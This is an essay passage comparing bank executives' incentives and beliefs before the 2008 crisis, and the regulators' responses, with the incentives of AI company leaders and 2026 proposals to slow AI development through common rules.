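A banker with good reason to sound calm may still have believed what he said. Economists have argued since the crisis about whether bank leaders saw the risks and took them because they were paid well to do so, or misjudged them. The answer matters for policy. The United States and many European governments restricted executives' pay at banks they had rescued. Bhagat and Bolton (2011) point out that such rules rest on the assumption that pay had encouraged excessive risk-taking. If the bankers believed their own reassurances, paying them differently might have changed little.

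### What executives at Bear Stearns and Lehman took home

Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers and James Cayne, who ran Bear Stearns until January 2008, each lost more than $900 million on paper when their firms collapsed. Several commentators concluded that pay could not have tempted them into recklessness, reasoning that nobody would knowingly risk his own fortune that way.

Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, tested this by adding up the cash bonuses and the proceeds from selling shares and options that the top five executives at each firm received between 2000 and 2008. They used the firms' and executives' SEC filings and left out salaries. Subtracting the value of the executives' holdings in 2000 gives their net gain.

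| Millions of dollars, at 2009 prices | Bear Stearns, top five | Lehman, top five | Cayne alone | Fuld alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | 327 | 164 | 88 | 62 |
| Net sales of shares and options | 1,106 | 850 | 289 | 461 |
| Holdings left after the collapse | 29 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Minus holdings in 2000 | 798 | 601 | 360 | 301 |
| Net gain (from unrounded figures) | 664 | 413 | 28 | 222 |

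Both executive teams made large net gains, while investors who held the shares throughout lost most of their money. Neither firm made anyone repay a bonus. Lehman paid 2007 bonuses partly for "navigating the difficult credit and mortgage market environments".

Both firms generally made executives wait five years before selling shares they received as pay, which should have encouraged patience. But most of these executives had been there long enough that they could sell another batch every year, so they always had a reason to care about the current share price.

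An executive can lose a fortune in a crash and still have had a bad incentive, as an example with invented numbers shows. An executive owns $50 million of shares. A risky strategy would earn him an extra $10 million a year, which he would keep even after a crash, but each year it would have a one-in-ten chance of making his shares worthless. He can expect to gain $10 million a year and lose $5 million, so the strategy benefits him financially. If the same strategy earns the other shareholders $200 million a year but puts $10 billion of their money at the same risk, they can expect a net loss of $800 million a year. If the crash comes, the executive loses his $50 million too, and he may be horrified by it.

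Cayne's figures don't fit this account well. He gained only $28 million over nine years, and he sold fewer than half as many shares as he kept. At the peak in January 2007 the shares he kept were worth $963 million, while his bonus for 2006 was about $18 million. An extra 2 percent chance of ruin would have cost him more, on average, than that bonus. Bebchuk and colleagues could reply that his shares were worth so much partly because Bear Stearns took such risks. Their study also covers only two firms, both known for collapsing, so it cannot show whether executives at safer banks had better incentives.

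Bebchuk and colleagues' figures refute the argument that executives who lost so much cannot have had a reason to gamble. The researchers say the figures do not prove that pay influenced any decision. They also concede that the executives did not expect the collapse, since the executives kept shares they could have sold.

### Chief executives who kept their shares

Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010) compared 95 American banks in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*. They calculated how many dollars each chief executive would have gained from a 1 percent rise in his bank's share price, given the shares and options he held at the end of 2006. If executives had been taking risks with other people's money, one might expect the banks whose chiefs had the most of their own money at stake to have done better in the crisis.

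Those banks did worse. When a chief executive's stake was one standard deviation larger, the bank's share return was 9.6 percentage points lower and its return on equity, the profit it made on its owners' money, was 10.5 points lower. Banks that paid bigger cash bonuses relative to salary or relied more on options did no worse than others. The pattern was much the same among the 54 banks in the sample that received government rescue money.

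More than three-quarters of the chief executives reported no share sales in 2007 or 2008 apart from those linked to options. On average, the chief executives lost $31.5 million on shares that had been worth $61.5 million, though the median loss was about $5 million. Fahlenbrach and Stulz also looked for reports that the executives had hedged against a fall in their shares, and found none. They think the executives took risks they expected to benefit shareholders, including themselves.

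Counting from the end of 2006 leaves out what the executives had already cashed in, a major omission for Bear Stearns and Lehman. Keeping shares in 2007 is also weaker evidence of confidence than it looks, because executives have to report their sales publicly and a large sale in August 2007 could have frightened a bank's lenders.

A more serious problem is that shareholders can profit from risks that are bad for everyone else. Suppose a bank has $100 of assets, $3 of it from its owners and $97 from lenders, which was roughly the ratio at Bear Stearns. It can take a gamble with even odds of gaining $5 or losing $10. The owners gain $5 if it succeeds but lose only their $3 if it fails, because the lenders, or a government that protects them, lose the other $7. The owners should therefore want the gamble, since they gain $1 on average even though the gamble as a whole loses $2.50 on average.

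Like other shareholders, a chief executive with a large shareholding would want the bank to take risks. The poor results at banks whose chiefs owned the most shares could therefore come from the incentives of shareholding rather than bonuses. They could also come from belief, because an executive who is too confident in his bank's strategy will tend to keep more of its shares. Fahlenbrach and Stulz make a good case that the crash surprised the people in charge, but an executive could have known about the risk and still been surprised when the crash came.

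### The mortgage bankers' own homes

People's home purchases are better evidence of what they think about house prices, because their employers don't pay them to buy. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) uses public records to trace every home that three groups of people bought or sold from 2000 to 2010. The first group was 400 people from the attendance list of the mortgage-securities industry's main conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006. Most were vice presidents, managing directors and other mid-level managers who traded or priced these securities. The comparison groups were 400 stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not specialize in property.

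Between 2004 and 2006, the bankers neither sold homes nor put off buying second or more expensive ones, as they could have done if they had seen the crash coming. In 2005 they made about 12 such purchases per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 among the analysts and 8 among the lawyers. The gap with the analysts is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap with the lawyers could be. The gap with the analysts was wider in Southern California, where the bubble was bigger, than in New York.

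All three groups would have done better by keeping the homes they owned in 2000. Trading homes cost the bankers 2.7 percentage points more than it cost the analysts. Among the bankers, those whose firms created and sold mortgage securities did about 6 points worse than those whose firms bought them. This is evidence against the theory that the sellers knew the securities were bad.

One objection is that mortgage bankers are not subprime borrowers, so a trader could have expected poor families in Nevada to default while feeling safe about his own house in Connecticut. The bankers also had more money to spend. Their average income when they bought a home rose by $92,000 between the early 2000s and the boom, compared with $58,000 for the analysts, and someone with a large bonus may buy a beach house even if he doubts the market.

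Cheng and colleagues could not see the bankers' other investments, so they could not rule out that some had bet against housing elsewhere. But the bankers did not become more cautious in buying homes. They paid an average of 3.4 times their income during the boom, up from 3.2 before it. Between 2007 and 2009 they were quicker than the other groups to sell the homes they had bought in the boom, as if they had expected the good pay to last.

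This is the best available evidence that people close to the mortgage market did not foresee a general housing crash. It covers the years when banks were building up their holdings, but most of the famous reassurances date from 2007 and 2008. By July 2007 Andrew Forster of AIG was privately expecting "enormous downgrades". A banker could have bought mortgage securities in good faith in 2005 and still not have been fully honest about them in 2007.

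Pay may also have shaped what bankers believed. Someone whose bonus depends on rising house prices has a motive to think they will rise, so a banker could be sincere and still be influenced by pay.

### How denial can spread

*Groupthink* (Bénabou 2013) shows how people who all see the same bad news can push one another into ignoring it. He argues that people enjoy looking forward to success and suffer from dreading failure, so ignoring a warning makes the present more pleasant but leads to a worse decision.

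Suppose five managers share equally in a venture. There is an 80 percent chance of good times, in which each manager's investment earns 10, or 2 for each of the five. In bad times it loses 10. Investing also takes effort, which the manager counts as a loss of 1. Each manager feels hope or dread about the result he expects, and this affects him as much as gaining or losing a quarter of that amount. Now all five learn that times are bad.

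| | His colleagues face the news | His colleagues ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| The manager faces the news | 0 | −10 |
| The manager ignores it | −0.5 | −9.5 |

If the others accept the bad news, they stop investing. A manager who does the same gains and loses nothing. If he alone ignores the news, he spends 1 on effort and later loses 2. Until then he expects all five investments to succeed and bring him 10, and the pleasure of expecting this is worth 2.5. His total is −0.5, so he does better to accept the news.

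If the others ignore the news, their four bad investments will cost him 8 whatever he does. Facing the news adds 2 of dread, for a total of −10. If he ignores it too, he spends 1 to do so and loses 10 on all five investments. But he can still hope, although less than before. He knows that people in this firm, himself included, overlook bad news, so he still gives bad times their original 20 percent chance. He therefore expects 6 on average, and that hope is worth 1.5 to him. His total is −9.5, so he ignores the news too.

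The same five people could therefore all be realists or all be deluded. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". It happens only if colleagues' mistakes do harm. If the colleagues' investments would still make a little money in bad times, as ordinary mortgages often do in a mild recession, their optimism makes bad news less frightening and so easier to accept.

This is a form of herding, since each manager would face the facts if the others did. But the managers aren't protecting their reputations, and they aren't learning from each other, because they all received the same news. Something similar can happen between banks that hold the same hard-to-sell assets. Each bank that keeps buying makes the eventual fall in price larger, which increases the losses the others would have to admit on their existing holdings.

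Bénabou expects the problem to be worst in new and complex businesses that usually make money but occasionally cause disaster, and among people who cannot easily leave. CDOs fit this description well. At Bear Stearns, employees still owned about 30 percent of the shares on the firm's last day. Bénabou also argues that employees tend to pick up realism or denial from their leaders, whose mistakes affect them most.

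Experiments support part of the theory. Bénabou cites studies in which people responded too little to bad news about their own intelligence scores, and some paid to avoid learning their exact result. Investors also check their portfolios online much more often on days when the market is up. But he acknowledges that nobody had formally studied this kind of denial across a whole firm or market, and an honest mistake would produce many of the same signs. One difference is that a person who is merely mistaken should welcome new information. Merrill Lynch's "Voldemort Book" fits the theory, but it is weak evidence because it was a trading-floor joke.

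### Why failing together can pay

Banks can also have a reason to take the same risks when nobody is deluded. In a 2007 working paper for the Bank of England, Acharya and Yorulmazer argued that if only one or two banks fail, healthy banks can buy them. If many fail at once, too few buyers remain, and the regulator's best choice is to rescue some or all of them. Banks that understand this would rather fail together than alone, so they take the same risks as their peers. Economists call this collective moral hazard.

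Suppose two banks each have a 10 percent chance of failing, and each receives a rescue worth 20 if both fail but nothing if it fails alone. If they take the same risk, they fail together 10 percent of the time, so each can expect 2 from the rescue. If they take independent risks, both fail only 1 percent of the time, and each can expect 0.2. Copying its rival is therefore worth 1.8 to a bank. It would choose its rival's investments even if it expected them to earn almost 1.8 less than the alternatives.

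Copying does not make either bank more likely to fail, but it makes the two ten times as likely to fail together and raises the expected cost of rescues from 0.4 to 4, so the public is worse off.

A bank that takes different risks from its rival may be able to buy that rival cheaply if it fails, as JPMorgan Chase bought Bear Stearns. If the two banks' risks are independent, there is a 9 percent chance that the bank survives and its rival fails. If the purchase is worth 20, that chance is worth 1.8, which exactly cancels the advantage of copying. Collective moral hazard therefore arises only if a rescue is worth more to a failing bank than a cheap purchase is to a surviving one.

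Five years later Farhi and Tirole applied similar reasoning, in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch and Systemic Bailouts*, to banks that borrow short-term and lend long-term. A central bank can help these banks by cutting interest rates, but it can't limit the cut to those that deserve it. Farhi and Tirole explain that much of the cost of a cut is the same however many banks are in trouble, while the benefit grows with the amount they have borrowed. The central bank would not cut rates to rescue one reckless bank, but it probably would if the whole industry had been reckless. Each bank's risky borrowing therefore makes the same borrowing safer for the others.

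Banks had been borrowing this way. Farhi and Tirole describe the off-balance-sheet companies that banks set up before 2007, which had almost no money of their own and relied on loans lasting less than a month on average. The banks had promised to supply cash if the companies could no longer get those loans.

There is little direct evidence that bank chiefs were counting on a rescue. In Erel and colleagues' study of super-senior holdings, the pattern across bank sizes suggested that they were not. Rescues also did little for the people in charge. Charles Prince and Stanley O'Neal lost their jobs long before the government put money into banks, and AIG's shareholders had to give up about 80 percent of the company.

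Lenders had much more to gain from rescues. A lender who expects the state to rescue a bank will accept a lower interest rate and ask fewer questions, so the bank can borrow cheaply and grow quickly without its chief executive ever thinking about a bailout. Collective moral hazard could therefore have operated even if bankers sincerely believed their banks were safe.

### OpenAI and the "backstop"

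In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, raised the possibility of government support and regretted it within hours. She told a Wall Street Journal event that the company was looking to banks, private equity and "maybe even governmental" sources for help with its enormous infrastructure costs. According to ITPro's *Governments should not pick winners or losers*, she spoke of a federal "backstop" or "guarantee" for the loans. Under such a guarantee, taxpayers would have to repay lenders if OpenAI could not.

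That night Friar wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that the word had "muddied the point", according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. Sam Altman also tried to limit the damage, writing that governments should not pick winners or losers. By Friday, Trump administration officials had ruled out a backstop, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

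Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the White House that OpenAI might be deliberately tying itself to the government and the economy so that officials would have to pay if its bets failed. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI* (2025) quotes her comparison with firms that borrow heavily and then "demand a taxpayer bailout". In *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, Albergotti (2025) rejected any parallel with the banks, arguing that technology companies fail all the time and nobody treats them as too big to fail.

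David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, refused a rescue on the grounds that the country had several leading AI companies and that if one failed, others would take its place, according to Storyboard18. This is a good argument against rescuing one company, but it does not apply if they all fail together. In Acharya and Yorulmazer's model, banks copy one another because a regulator finds it easy to refuse to rescue one bank and hard to refuse them all. Investors who take Sacks's reasoning seriously should worry more about an AI company that makes an unusual bet than about one that spends on data centers like everyone else.

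The episode is weak evidence that OpenAI was planning on a bailout. Friar was asking for cheaper loans, a subsidy a company can want even if it expects to repay every dollar. Officials refused quickly, and they might find it easier to let an AI company fail than a bank, since its customers would lose a service rather than their savings. But according to Storyboard18, Friar also implied that the government already saw AI as a strategic asset. An industry that can present itself as vital to national security has a better chance of a rescue, whatever officials say in advance.

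Hope of a financial rescue could encourage AI companies to borrow more and build faster, which might increase catastrophe risk. But that hope gives their leaders no reason to describe the risk as small.

### What AI leaders stand to lose

No government can rescue anyone from human extinction, so an AI leader cannot expect help if the whole industry makes the same fatal mistake. He would also die with everyone else, which gives him a stronger personal reason to avoid disaster than any pay scheme could give a bank's chief executive.

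The banks' record suggests that this should reassure us only a little. The chief executives in Fahlenbrach and Stulz's study who had the most to lose ran the banks that did worst. A leader with a large personal stake has a reason to judge the danger carefully but can still get it wrong. An AI leader can also enjoy money, influence and fame for years before any catastrophe, much as Lehman's executives enjoyed their bonuses before the bank failed.

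Smaller disasters could leave a leader's fortune mostly intact. If a company worth $100 billion caused $500 billion of damage, it could pay for at most a fifth of it, and victims or taxpayers would bear the rest. The company's collapse would not affect the money its leaders had already made by selling shares.

Money is probably not the main motive for every leader. Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI, and Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Leaders can still be drawn to running the company that changes the world, and a pay reform designed for bankers would do nothing about that.

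Bénabou's conditions for denial seem to fit AI even better than they fit CDOs. The technology is new and complex, it usually makes money, its worst outcome is terrible, and nobody could escape that outcome. Yet several AI leaders talk openly about it. In Bénabou's model, very bad news can end a group's denial, but it can also deepen it when people's fates are closely tied. If these leaders are in denial, it is more likely about their own role. A leader can admit that AI might kill everyone and still avoid asking whether his company makes that more likely.

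### Evidence of what AI leaders believe

In 2007 some bankers were gloomier in private than in public. If AI leaders' warnings are marketing, as some critics say, one would expect the leaders to be calmer in private than in public.

The few private messages that have come out do not show this. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI. He thought it almost certainly could not, so it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. The e-mail, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, is consistent with what Altman had written on his blog that February about the danger of superhuman AI. His reasoning also resembles Prince's argument about buyout loans, since he expects the race to go ahead with or without him.

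But Musk was already well known for fearing AI, and Altman wanted his support, so Altman had a reason to sound worried in private as well. In another e-mail from the same lawsuit, sent in September 2017, Ilya Sutskever, writing for himself and Greg Brockman, asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. Both men had founded OpenAI with Altman almost two years earlier. If they could not tell what motivated him, outsiders are unlikely to work it out from his e-mails or essays.

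A sacrifice is more convincing evidence of belief than a written statement. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company. He expected this to cost him shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth, although OpenAI later let former employees keep their shares. His refusal is strong evidence that he meant his warnings. No chief executive of a leading AI company has made a comparable sacrifice by stopping work for long.

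It is hard to test AI leaders' beliefs as well as Cheng and colleagues tested those of mortgage bankers. Altman told The New Yorker in 2016 that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and land in Big Sur he could fly to. He listed an AI attack, an engineered virus and nuclear war among the disasters people feared. A gas mask would be much more useful against a virus than against AI, so his supplies suggest a general worry about disasters rather than a particular view of AI.

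Researchers could compare how much AI staff save for retirement with how much equally paid engineers elsewhere save. But low savings would not distinguish fear from hope, because someone who expects to be dead in ten years and someone who expects AI to make everybody rich both have little reason to save. Share sales have a similar weakness. Since Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq in November 2026, its top executives have had to report their trades, as Cayne and Fuld did. Those reports may eventually show what the executives think of Anthropic's share price, but not whether they expect extinction, since selling shares would not protect them from it.

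Internal budgets would be more useful. Computing power is scarce at every frontier AI firm, and a leader who gives a large share of it to safety research is less likely to build the best model. If he does so when no outsider is watching, he probably believes the danger is real. Records of what safety teams requested, and which requests their leaders refused, would be better still. The FTC's demands for safety documents and the lawsuits against OpenAI may make some of these records public, though lawyers looking for wrongdoing will pick out the refusals.

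## Asking regulators to restrain everyone

If no firm will hold back while its rivals go ahead, a rule that binds them all could let them hold back together. American regulators tried this with risky mortgages in 2006 and with leveraged loans in 2013. In 2026 the leaders of several AI companies asked governments for something similar.

### The mortgage guidance of 2006

In 2005 about 30 percent of American mortgages let borrowers put off repaying what they owed, up from 10 percent in 2003, according to congressional auditors' figures in WilmerHale's *Interagency Guidance on Nontraditional Mortgage Products* (2006). Suppose a borrower owes $300,000 at 7 percent, so the interest is $1,750 a month. His lender lets him pay $1,035 and adds the rest to his debt. After five years he owes about $351,000. If he then has to repay it over the remaining 25 years, his monthly payment jumps to about $2,480.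 If he can't afford that, he has to sell the house or refinance, which is much harder once house prices stop rising.

In December 2005 the Federal Reserve and four other agencies published draft guidance on these loans. They wanted lenders to check that a borrower could afford full payments at the normal interest rate, including payments on any unpaid interest added to the debt. The guidance would not be binding. Susan Bies, a Fed governor at the time, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that some of her colleagues thought that if they "just put out guidance, the banks would get the message".

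The American Bankers Association objected that the draft overstated the risk of these mortgages. The agencies received about 100 letters, and most of the banks and industry groups that wrote called the guidance too prescriptive, according to the Federal Register's *Interagency Guidance on Nontraditional Mortgage Product Risks* (2006). Many commenters disliked the repayment test because it assumed what they considered a worst case, that borrowers would make only the minimum payments. Consumer groups and several community bankers wanted stricter rules, and some warned of severe problems in a downturn.

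Many letters also complained that the guidance would not cover every lender, so federally supervised lenders would lose business to the others. Charles Prince of Citigroup later used similar reasoning to explain why his bank needed a common rule for buyout loans, whereas these lenders used it to criticize the guidance. Their complaint had some basis, because the guidance applied only to insured institutions and their affiliates, and state regulators' associations had merely promised to offer a similar version for state-licensed lenders. Consumers Union praised the guidance but still worried about "millions of high-risk, unaffordable loans" outside it, according to Consumer Reports' *Letter to various agencies commending the Guidance on Nontraditional Mortgage Product Risk*.

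The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), one of the agencies that had published the draft, also resisted it. The OTS oversaw thrifts, savings banks that mostly make home loans. Its director, John Reich, argued that thrifts had shown they could manage these mortgages "through all kinds of economic cycles", according to ProPublica. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the OTS's opposition helped delay the guidance for almost a year. ProPublica, citing a Washington Post investigation, reported that the regulators finished it quickly once a congressional committee began asking questions.

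The agencies issued the final version on 29 September 2006, about two months after house prices had peaked. They kept the repayment test but did not ban any of the practices that worried them, such as lending without full proof of income. They also said they had not meant to set hard limits on how many of these loans a lender could hold. The industry therefore gained more from the delay than from changes to the text. An earlier start might have prevented some of the loans made in 2006, but not those made in the previous two years.

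National Mortgage News reported that Kerry Killinger, chief executive of Washington Mutual, the largest thrift, expected the guidance to have only a "limited" effect on the company's loans of this kind. He also wanted all mortgage lenders to face the same standards.

### Countrywide changes its supervisor

Six weeks after the agencies issued the guidance, Countrywide, the country's biggest mortgage lender, announced that it would give up its national bank charter. It planned to move $88.9 billion of assets to a thrift charter, according to American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* (2006). The OTS would replace its existing supervisors, the Fed and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks.

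Countrywide said it wanted to work with one regulator instead of two, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Countrywide seeks to become savings bank* (2006). That was plausible, but its executives discussed other reasons in private. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission quotes an internal briefing paper that described the OTS as less intrusive than the Fed and "less sophisticated". Angelo Mozilo, the chief executive, wrote to colleagues that the Fed seemed to be "now troubled by pay options while the OTS is not". Pay options were mortgages like the one in the example, and they accounted for much of Countrywide's volume and profit.

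The OTS had signed the same guidance as the Fed and the OCC, so by moving to the OTS, Countrywide could change its enforcer but not the rules it was given. American Banker reported that people widely expected the OTS to apply the guidance with more restraint, though one industry lobbyist said this was because the OTS understood mortgages better.

The OTS had its own reasons to welcome Countrywide. It was funded by fees from the firms it oversaw and competed with other regulators for the largest ones (UPI, 2008). Washington Mutual alone provided 12 to 15 percent of the agency's budget, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. A regulator that depends on a few large firms risks losing income by being strict if those firms can leave. In 2006 Citigroup had decided to move $174 billion of assets from thrifts to its national bank, which the OCC supervised. That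 decision also suggests that not every firm was looking for the most lenient supervisor.

The OTS approved Countrywide's switch in the week of 8 March 2007, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *OTS Approves Countrywide’s Thrift Charter Bid, Alignment of Regulatory, Business Objectives Complete* (2007). Subprime lenders were already closing by then, so the new supervisor could have had little influence on Countrywide's lending during the boom. The episode is better evidence of what a large lender wanted from a regulator than of the damage a lenient regulator did. In Senate testimony, McCoy (2009) made the broader charge that lenders and regulators had become "locked in a competitive race to the bottom".

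### Why bankers fought one rule and Prince wanted another

In June 2007, nine months after the agencies finished the mortgage guidance, Prince privately asked officials to tighten banks' lending for buyouts. The mortgage industry had recently spent most of a year resisting limits on its own loans.

Profit can explain both positions. A common limit would have given banks more bargaining power with private equity firms, which could play one bank off against another. Mortgage lenders had much less to gain from a common limit, because a family taking out a mortgage couldn't bargain that way and the lender could often sell the loan at a profit.

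However, the people who opposed the mortgage guidance may not have been the same people who wanted limits on buyout loans. A trade association speaks for many banks, which may disagree, and Prince said Citigroup had turned down some of the most aggressive subprime business. The setting probably mattered too, because letters to a regulator become public, while Prince could ask for limits at a private dinner without annoying the private equity firms whose business he wanted.

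His request came too late to test whether an order would have worked, since investors stopped buying buyout loans within weeks.

### The leveraged-lending guidance of 2013

In March 2013, more than five years after Prince resigned, the Fed, the OCC and the FDIC gave banks something close to what he had asked for. In joint guidance on leveraged lending, they warned that debt above six times a company's yearly earnings was a cause for concern in most industries.

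Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, found that the guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and only after the agencies clarified it. The agencies did this by publishing answers to common questions in November 2014, twenty months after issuing the guidance. The paper also found that lending moved to nonbanks, which make loans without taking deposits and face much lighter supervision.

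These findings support part of Prince's argument. He had said no bank could act alone, and large banks did respond when supervisors put pressure on all of them. But private equity firms could borrow elsewhere, so they did not have to accept stricter terms from the banks.

Kim and colleagues did not find that nonbanks lent more carelessly than banks, but they found that nonbanks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund their growing lending. If so, some of the risk returned to the banks indirectly.

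Suppose a bank stops lending $100 million to indebted companies and lends the money to investment funds instead. The funds add $43 million from their own investors and lend the companies $143 million. If the companies repay only 60 percent, the funds get back about $86 million. The bank loses about $14 million, compared with $40 million if it had made the loans itself, because the funds' investors take the first losses. The bank is safer, but the companies now owe $43 million more, so the rule has failed if its purpose was to limit risky lending rather than to protect banks.

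The OCC and the FDIC withdrew from the guidance on 5 December 2025, according to the OCC's *Leveraged Lending* (2025). Orrick's *OCC and FDIC rescind old guidance and provide eight lending points* (2025) reports that they called it "overly restrictive" and said it had helped to shift market share from banks to unregulated lenders. They also pointed out that nobody had formally submitted it to Congress, although the Government Accountability Office had decided it was a rule, according to American Banker's *OCC, FDIC scrap 2013 post-crisis leveraged-loan guidance*.

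Banks that the OCC and the FDIC supervise now have to follow general principles of safe lending, and the two agencies may issue revised guidance. The Fed, which had issued the original guidance with them, had not acted to rescind it when their withdrawal took effect, according to White & Case's *Comptroller of the Currency and FDIC withdraw from Interagency Leveraged Lending Guidance*.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saw the rise of private credit (loans by investment firms) as a sign that banks carried too heavy a burden, according to Banking Dive. The growth of lending outside the banks could equally have been a reason to extend the rule to nonbanks. Martin Gruenberg, a former chairman of the FDIC, noted that some of these lenders borrow heavily and have deep connections to banks. KKR and Blackstone, two of the big names in private credit, used bank loans in 2007 to buy First Data and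 Hilton, respectively.

Bank lending to private credit has grown over the past decade, according to a Boston Fed report described in *Study shows growing bank entanglement with private credit* (Volkova, 2026). By October 2026 the Fed was reviewing how Morgan Stanley, Barclays and other banks valued such loans (DiMauro, 2026, *Private-credit worries spur Fed review*). That month, Fed governor Lisa Cook said private credit did not seem to pose additional risks to the financial system for now, but officials needed more information about it (Volkova, 2026, *Fed's Cook downplays systemic risks posed by private credit*). The 2013 guidance can explain only part of the growth in this lending, since investors looking for higher returns would have put money into private credit anyway.

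### The antitrust waiver and the subscribers' lawsuit

Prince said he could not ask rival banks to tighten their terms together because that would have been illegal. AI companies have the same problem. In his September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for a legal safe harbor so that companies could slow down together without antitrust risk, Parekh reports. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work need not wait for one.

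Both could be right, because they were talking about different kinds of work. A company can improve its monitoring or pause its own training without anyone's permission, as OpenAI did in August. An agreement between rivals to limit how fast they improve their products is much closer to what antitrust law forbids.

On 18 September, six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. American law generally allows competitors to reach the same decision separately, so the subscribers need evidence that the companies agreed on something. Similar statements alone are weak evidence, since the leaders could have made them separately in response to the same information. The private talks between the three largest labs could be stronger evidence, depending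 on what they discussed.

Even an unsuccessful lawsuit could make AI executives more careful about endorsing one another's warnings. Bankers in 2007 had a reason to make similar statements, but AI companies' lawyers may now advise their leaders against it.

A waiver would also do less than the order Prince wanted, because it would let companies make an agreement without forcing any of them to join or penalizing those that broke it. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

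### How Washington and London answered

President Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown on 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay. He called Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and Huang held the phone to the microphone. "The AI danger is a hoax," Trump told the audience, according to Parekh. He had posted that morning that the only guardrail AI needed was a "high-IQ president", and he criticized Amodei by name. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, was a little more open to guardrails and said they might "potentially" be necessary.

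Trump's administration had nevertheless restrained AI companies that summer. In June he signed an executive order for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before their release. The order explicitly created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

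The government can therefore stop a leading company quickly, which the bank regulators of 2006 failed to do in a year of work on mortgages. But companies can rely on a common rule only if they know it binds their rivals too. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). A company that delayed a model at the government's request could not easily tell whether officials would ask the same of its competitors.

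Britain was more receptive to the companies' warnings, though its response is not yet binding. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). These measures do not include a limit on the speed of development, the part of Amodei's plan that no company could carry out alone.

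Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). One reason to start with principles is that a law in one country might push companies elsewhere. But this approach also resembles the Fed governors' reliance on guidance, which they hoped banks would heed, and it lets any country that objects to the principles delay the British law.

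### What the companies ask for and what they lobby for

Alex Bores, the New York legislator who accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat state audit bills, wrote that technology companies have a long history of "messaging one thing" and paying lobbyists and trade associations to do the opposite, Axios reported. Bores is not neutral, because Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned against him when he ran for Congress.

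The companies took different positions on an earlier bill, California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and hire outside auditors. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that the federal government should set such rules. Anthropic asked for changes, and after the bill's author narrowed it, Amodei wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

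Anthropic's part in this could be seen as weakening the bill or improving it. It wanted the state to have less power to act before any harm had occurred, which would matter a great deal if the first serious harm were a catastrophe. But it then gave the weaker bill qualified support, whereas the American Bankers Association told regulators they had exaggerated the risk.

OpenAI's support in September 2026 for a House plan to put outside assessors in the big labs was a real change from its position on SB 1047, but consistent with its preference for federal rules. Countrywide had a similar interest in 2006. According to American Banker, one attraction of the thrift charter was that the OTS had firmer legal authority than the OCC to override state laws. A company that must follow fifty different state laws has a fair complaint. The company's sincerity depends on whether the federal rule it supports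 is as strict as the state rules it opposes, and whether it keeps supporting that rule as legislators fill in the details.

AI leaders have more opportunities than Prince had to show that they mean what they say. Prince made one private request, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic can send lobbyists to every hearing on a bill. Legislators can compare the amendments the companies request with the essays they publish. Those amendments would be better evidence of sincerity than the essays or Bores's general accusation.

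### Whether the same gaps would open in AI

Delay could do more harm in AI than it did with mortgages. The mortgage guidance took nine months to go from published draft to final text. In September 2026 Amodei feared that a swarm of agents capable of taking over the internet could be 6 to 12 months away. If legislators had published a draft the day his essay appeared and worked at the same pace, they would have finished in June 2027, in the middle of that period.

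AI companies may be able to choose their evaluators, much as Countrywide could choose among several competing federal supervisors, although AI companies have no such choice of supervisors. A company that voluntarily invites evaluators also decides whom to invite. Evaluators who expect to lose their access after a harsh report are in much the same position as the OTS, which could lose its largest fee payers. A law could avoid this problem by having the government assign and pay the evaluators.

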